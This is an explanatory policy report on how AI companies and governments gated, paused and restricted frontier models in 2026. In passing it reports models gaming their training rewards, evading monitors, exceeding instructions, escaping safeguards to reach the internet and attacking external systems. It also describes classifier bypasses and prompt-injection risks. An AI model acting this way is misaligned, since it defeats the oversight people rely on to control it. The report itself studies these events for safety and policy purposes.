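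The argument about vague thresholds is less convincing than the one about competition. Anthropic had already shown that it could act under uncertainty when it activated ASL-3 without being sure that it had to, and it described the costs as reasonable. Vague evidence makes it harder to decide when to pause, whereas competition might make pausing useless if rivals would continue with fewer precautions. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on what other companies would do, and on whether Anthropic's example would influence them.

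Anthropic replaced the promise mainly with disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", but it publicly grades its progress toward them. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security projects.

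The new policy also requires outside review, but only for reports that cover a model past the AI research threshold and omit too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic deserves credit for seeking METR's early reviews before its rules required any, but it could have stopped seeking them without breaking the policy.

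### What happens if a rival is less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to change its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

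The requirement to tell the public prevents OpenAI from lowering its standards quietly, but the condition about overall risk is a weaker safeguard. If a dangerous model is already available, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk, and the next company could say the same about a third. The total risk could keep growing even though each adjustment might look small.

OpenAI's rules apply unless a rival's behaviour gives the company a reason to loosen them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, by contrast, commits Anthropic to a delay only if its rivals are well behind or are acting safely. In the following table, an "advanced model" is one that has crossed Anthropic's AI research threshold.

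| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have an advanced model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead is significant |
| Every rival that has or will soon have an advanced model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed those rivals' overall precautions, and delay until it can |
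| At least one such rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not list the third situation, but it follows from the other two. It also seems the most likely, because several companies are developing models of similar ability and one careless company is enough to bring it about. Anthropic would also need "strong evidence" that every rival was being careful, and it might not be able to get that evidence even if they all were.

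Anthropic can still pause in any of these situations, and it added a sentence in April 2026 to clarify this. If it decides to continue mainly because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse, though both approving bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

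The research threshold matters more under this arrangement than its wording suggests, because the commitments to delay and the main requirement for outside review both depend on it. Anthropic clarified in July that a constant rate of progress would not cross the threshold, however much AI contributed to that progress, so neither the commitments nor the review requirement would apply in that case.

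### Which commitments the companies kept

Companies have kept the commitment to publish their assessments. OpenAI released its findings on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and its later system card included unfavourable results, such as Astra's ability to evade monitors. Anthropic now publishes more about its overall risks than it did in 2023, although it removes some of the most informative evidence. Publishing an assessment is much easier for a company than delaying a release, and laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure.

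The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI could keep publishing system cards while fewer people independent of its product teams checked them.

The companies have also added safeguards when models reached or came close to a threshold, and this is the best evidence that thresholds work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for biology. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against hacking with each release since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that category. OpenAI might have added some of these protections anyway, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but Astra's classification directly led it to monitor all the model's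 tool use inside the company.

The commitment to stop development has been the least durable part of these frameworks. Anthropic withdrew its general promise, and OpenAI applied its own only in part. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, but it let other work on Astra continue wherever the new security requirements were in place. This may satisfy the rule that development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, since OpenAI wrote the requirements as it went along, but it is a much looser restriction than most people would have expected from the word "halt".

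## Models and features that companies withheld or withdrew

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has halted its research, but they can easily see whether a model or feature is on sale. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have held back several models and several features, for reasons ranging from copyright to hacking.

| What the company held back | Start | Stated reason | Who still had access | How long it lasted and what ended it |
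|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing in ChatGPT | 3 July 2023 | It sometimes reproduced the full text of web pages | Nobody | 12 weeks, until websites could refuse visits |
| Deep research for developers | February 2025 | Uncertainty about mass persuasion | Paying ChatGPT users | Nearly five months, until OpenAI released versions for developers |
| Memory in ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | A prompt injection could leak what ChatGPT remembered | Nobody, though ordinary chats kept memory | Apparently until OpenAI retired the agent |
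| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 organisations, then about 200 from June | Never released publicly, but a model of similar ability followed after nine weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | It lacks the strict safeguards of the public version | Approved organisations | Still restricted, though more people can apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Possibly Critical hacking ability | OpenAI's staff and selected testers | 27 days, until OpenAI had new safeguards; advanced hacking remains limited |
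| Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the necessary standard | Not disclosed | Still in force in early December |

Four of the seven holds ended, or lost most of their effect, within five months. A short hold can still succeed, since a company may only want time to fix something. The reason a hold ended is therefore at least as informative as its length.

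### Three features of ChatGPT

OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature about two months after offering it to subscribers. ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a web page when asked, and OpenAI wanted to fix this out of fairness to content owners. Browsing returned on 27 September 2023, by which time ChatGPT identified itself to websites and followed robots.txt, a file publishers can use to tell automated visitors to keep out.

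In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web for many minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI said in the system card that it would keep the model out of its developer interface while it improved its methods for measuring persuasion. It thought the model was too slow and expensive for mass disinformation, but wanted to study how AI might tailor persuasive messages to individuals. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and on 26 June it released two deep research models to developers. It doesn't appear to have published the results it was waiting for, so it may have released them mainly because its priorities had changed.

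OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT recall earlier conversations, because a prompt injection could have made the agent send details from them to an attacker. OpenAI said it might add memory later, but does not seem to have announced that it had before it retired the agent. Of the three features, memory is the only one OpenAI withheld to protect users from attacks on an agent, and it was probably withheld the longest.

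### Mythos Preview and its selected partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model publicly (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*). *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic withheld it to give the software industry time to prepare.

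Anthropic gave members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, access to the model. Anthropic (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation among the initial partners, so the hold did not exclude its largest competitors. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also joined. Members were supposed to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had anything comparable.

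Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, on condition that they met its security requirements. The figure of 10,000 comes from the company that built the model, and it includes any flaws that were found but not fixed, which are still dangerous. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that the restriction gave defenders the head start it was supposed to.

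Anthropic never presented the hold as a permanent limit on public access to models this capable. In April, according to a blog post by the AI company WaveSpeedAI that quotes its position, Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It has not made Mythos Preview generally available, and it reached the goal much sooner than many people probably expected.

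### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model.

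Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". These guardrails were new classifiers that check each request before Fable 5 answers it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they check for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and the development of advanced AI.

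When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request usually goes to Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5 will tidy up a spreadsheet itself, but if a user asks it to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, the classifier should send the request to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This is gentler than a refusal, because someone whose harmless question mentions a virus still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

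On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but not its strict safeguards for biology and hacking. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as an upgrade for Glasswing members who had been using Mythos Preview.

### Whether Anthropic restricted the model or its uses

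In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even from people with harmless uses for it, such as a novelist who wanted help with a plot. From June it limited some uses of a publicly available paid model to people it had approved.

The narrower restriction is much easier to maintain. Most customers never ask for anything the classifiers are meant to stop, so they have little reason to complain, and Anthropic can earn money from the model while the restriction is in force. These are good reasons to expect it to last, and Anthropic kept the same division when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

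Releasing a model with a classifier protects less than withholding it, because anyone with an account can try to get past the classifier. According to the Center for AI Safety, researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days and got help with hacking that the model was supposed to refuse. This reportedly prompted a US government order on 12 June, which led Anthropic to temporarily disable both new models for every customer.

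Anthropic admitted that people could bypass the safeguards. It argued that probably no developer can prevent this completely, and that Fable 5's protections were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too dangerous to release, and that if the safeguards are easy to defeat, the public has something close to that version.

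The disagreement depends on how much of Mythos 5's ability a successful trick unlocks and how much skill the trick requires. An attacker who needs weeks of work to get one answer gains less than someone who has Mythos 5. The reports of Amazon's discovery do not settle either question. In November, however, Anthropic concluded that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. That suggests the approach it adopted in June needs continual improvement to remain effective, whereas withholding a model does not.

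Anthropic at first intended the limit on AI development to be invisible, so a customer who asked for help building a language model might have received a weaker model's answer without knowing it. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to make these interventions visible but kept the limit.

Anthropic said it was concerned about accelerating AI progress, but critics suspected that it did not want to help its competitors. The rule is poor evidence for either motive, since both would produce it. However, it does little to slow Anthropic, whose own researchers increasingly rely on Claude.

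### Who counts as an approved user

The group with access to the less restricted models has grown. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and about 200 were eligible by June. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocking classifiers. The programme includes Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members move to its "Specialized Access" tier. Access is still restricted, but it now depends on an application instead of an invitation.

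A list of approved users protects outsiders only if those users behave as expected. Project Glasswing is for defence, but according to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported in June that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. The agency may well have had permission, but the report still shows that approved users do not necessarily use the model only for defence.

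Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. At the end of August, almost three months after giving partners access to Mythos 5, Anthropic was still preparing safety practices for them. Anthropic's recommendations to outside testers, which cover sandboxes and live monitoring, would be a natural starting point for those practices.

### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

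OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, slowed its development and warned that the release might be late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview four months earlier, but that model was already finished.

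The hold on Astra ended on 3 September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a limited set of business customers got it first, including members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defence. OpenAI promised other paying users access within days. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking tasks. Approved Daybreak customers can use Astra for common defensive work, but not to develop attacks. OpenAI at first limited the more advanced abilities to testers, but planned to extend some of them to defenders through a service called Daybreak Blue.

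Besides safety, OpenAI had a practical reason to release Astra slowly. A spokesperson told Forlini that it was "a very large model" and that a limited launch would give the company time to add computing capacity. When a company has two reasons for a staged release, outsiders can't easily tell how long it would have lasted if safety were the only one.

OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its safeguards, and Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers gave each model the hardest hacking tasks along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. The delay probably explains only part of the improvement, because OpenAI credits several long-running projects,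 some of which changed the earliest stages of training.

### Gates inside the company

A release gate does not reduce the risks of a model that its developer is already using, so both companies have begun to put conditions on internal deployment too.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic was concerned about agents that worked for long periods with network access, and a day was too short to test them properly. The institute concludes that companies should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring, and should periodically renew a model's permission to operate. This seems right,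 although gradual deployment works only if somebody is prepared to withdraw access when monitoring shows a problem.

OpenAI's rules for Astra and similar models require a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, a stricter response than the temporary pause it had imposed on its long-running model.

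In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the full internal deployment of another frontier model, which it did not name. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. This could be one of the year's more important restrictions, because an agent inside an AI company can have access to so much. But Anthropic has said too little about the model, the limits and how long they lasted for outsiders to judge how strict they were.

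### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face included several pauses, which news reports sometimes treated as one. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

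The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for more than five weeks after the company disclosed the attack, and in September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better classifier.

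Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had started adding notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checks them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after repairing them.

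Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Conditions like these make it harder to end a pause out of impatience, though Anthropic did not publish the criteria.

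Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around safeguards and reached the internet. This may be a later pause, or the summer pause with the wrong date.

### Anthropic's decisions in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several further measures at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause in AI development as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He argues for slowing down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

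Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the measure customers are most likely to notice, because it has delayed some launches. Models that were already public remain available.

The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic primarily wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular incident prompted the delay. The six weeks apply to the pretraining of a model that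 doesn't exist yet, although Johnson describes them as a delay to a release.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 technical staff off the teams that advance its models. Many of them will work on alignment.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one.

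These measures have quite different effects on what agents can do:

| Measure in 2026 | Does it restrict agents' actions? | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to research runs with code execution or internet tools | Yes, inside the company | Yes |
| OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning | Only the agents in the paused training | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments | Only the agents in those environments | Yes |
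| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Yes, because customers' agents cannot use the new models | Probably very little |
| Anthropic's limits on internal use of one model | Yes, inside the company | Probably somewhat |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | It rules out one kind of work for two weeks | Yes |

The pretraining delay is the clearest case of a measure that only slows development. Every agent that Anthropic and its customers were running in November can still do exactly what it could do before. OpenAI's halt in July, by contrast, directly removed code execution and internet access from its research models. It also had the most visible lasting result, since those models now have to work inside stronger sandboxes.

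None of the companies has published a precise test for ending these measures. Anthropic has not specified how well its classifiers must perform before general releases resume, and Amodei has said that pretraining could be delayed again if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic could therefore be stricter than it planned, but it could just as easily decide that modest progress is enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

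### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The figure is so low partly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and any such forecast depends heavily on assumptions about how AI research works. But the estimate would have to be about ten times too low for the delay to dangerous capabilities to approach a month.

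The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every important new model. Anthropic has promised only to try it, but Lifland's group estimates that keeping it throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Lifland judges the pretraining delay by how much longer it gives the world to prepare for dangerous AI, and by that measure it achieves almost nothing. Anthropic's stated aim was to make one model better aligned and harder to steal. Six weeks of work by more than 100 additional people might do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Nobody will know whether the work succeeded until Anthropic has trained the model and published evidence about it.

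### Rivals and open-weight models

A company can control access only to its own models. In August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the biggest limit on what a release gate can achieve. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards or run the models without classifiers. How long a gate can keep an ability out of general circulation therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the withheld model.

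If the lag in hacking ability were six months, downloadable models about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have appeared around October. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have delayed public access to that level of ability by about half a year. The real lag could be longer, because open-weight developers may take more time to match a model they can't use and study.

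A few months can be valuable when a restriction is meant to give defenders a head start. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in less than two months. The same restriction would be much less useful to a company that hoped to prevent misuse of a capability indefinitely, because attackers could eventually switch to a model that nobody controls.

Theft could end the head start much sooner. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would have the unrestricted model immediately, without having to trick a classifier or apply for approval. A company gains little by withholding a model that others can copy, so Anthropic's security work matters more to its release gates than the estimate of two to three days might suggest.

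Closed rivals are a somewhat different problem, because they can impose gates of their own. Amodei's answer to competition is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Events in 2026 partly fit this idea. OpenAI divided Astra's abilities between the public and approved users about three months after Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disclosed its summer training pause two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. But the companies might have taken these steps independently, since both had models that were dangerously good at hacking, both had been embarrassed by their agents, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public letter asking for help to slow development.

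## Government power over releases

A government, unlike a company, can in principle restrict every developer's models, and the developers cannot lift those restrictions themselves. In June 2026 the US government for the first time ordered an AI company to restrict access to its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

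Anthropic received the order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after it launched both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

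Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered foreign nationals from all countries. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

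It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be an export. But a person who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

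Commerce might reply that a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program, which is possible with a lot of work. The rules on foreigners inside the United States still do not cover sharing the finished program. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

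The evidence behind the order is also disputed. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, written during the shutdown, traced the order to a technique that someone had posted on X. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

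If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the same ability was still on sale elsewhere after the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers could check it fairly easily. The government's side is harder to assess because the letter gave no details of its concern. Officials may reasonably have worried that a safeguard with one known flaw after three days had others, which would justify a short suspension while they checked.

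The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability.

Commerce loosened the order on 26 June, letting selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted it on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

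Anthropic also had to promise to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

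The order cut off access through Anthropic, but it was blunt. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hampering their defensive work.

### The executive order on testing

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that could automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon would not come under the order unless it was also good at hacking.

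A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than those partners. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and it rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval process for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a process without a statute authorizing it.

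### How officials have used it

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch on 26 June at the government's request, more than a month before officials finished the framework. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, so the limit lasted about 12 days.

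The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch, although the two think tanks have quite different politics.

They are probably right about the pressure. OpenAI had seen Commerce take a rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. But a licensing system also needs a consequence for refusing, and no company is known to have refused. The order against Anthropic was based on export law, not the testing framework, and concerned a model that was already on sale.

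Secrecy makes it hard to tell what has happened since. Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)), then briefed selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models it covered. The Center for AI Safety adds that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Outsiders can read and debate OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, but not the NSA's.

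On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

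### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is unusual because most rules apply only once a model is on the market.

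SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model, but it requires a company to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise is illegal. The company can change the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its general commitment to pause would therefore probably have been lawful under SB 53, provided it published its reasons.

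New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments removed this release gate and left the disclosure requirements.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this category if training it took at least 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

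Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess specified risks, including loss of control, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The code contains a release gate, but the developer decides whether its own model passes. The check on that decision is the Commission's power to withdraw a model, which it does not appear to have used yet.

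| Rule | Publish | Test | Report incidents | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | No set tests, but developers must disclose their own assessments | Within 15 days, or one day if lives are in imminent danger | No power |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Within 72 hours | No power |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data, with most safety documents going to regulators | Required, including simulated attacks | Required | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
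| US executive order, June 2026 | No duty | Voluntary, with classified benchmarks | No duty | No power |
| US export law, as Commerce used it | No duty | No duty | No duty, though Anthropic promised to report malicious activity | Yes, on a disputed legal basis |

### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried several times to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Republicans later dropped a similar measure from a defence bill (Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against the "patchwork" of state rules (National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 seems to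 have remained in force.

The most serious attempt is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate deployment and use (eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). The draft's duties for frontier developers closely follow SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315 (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft would also require independent audits.

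Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks it is harmful overall because it overrides state law. Overriding state law might be worthwhile if the federal duties were clearly stronger and certain to survive. Otherwise, states would give up the power to write stronger rules for three years, during which models are likely to change a great deal.

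### Proposals for stronger gates

On 10 June, two days before the government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed giving it a similar power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. Models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to undergo outside testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

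Amodei had earlier supported only transparency laws, arguing that rules written too soon would miss the real dangers. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

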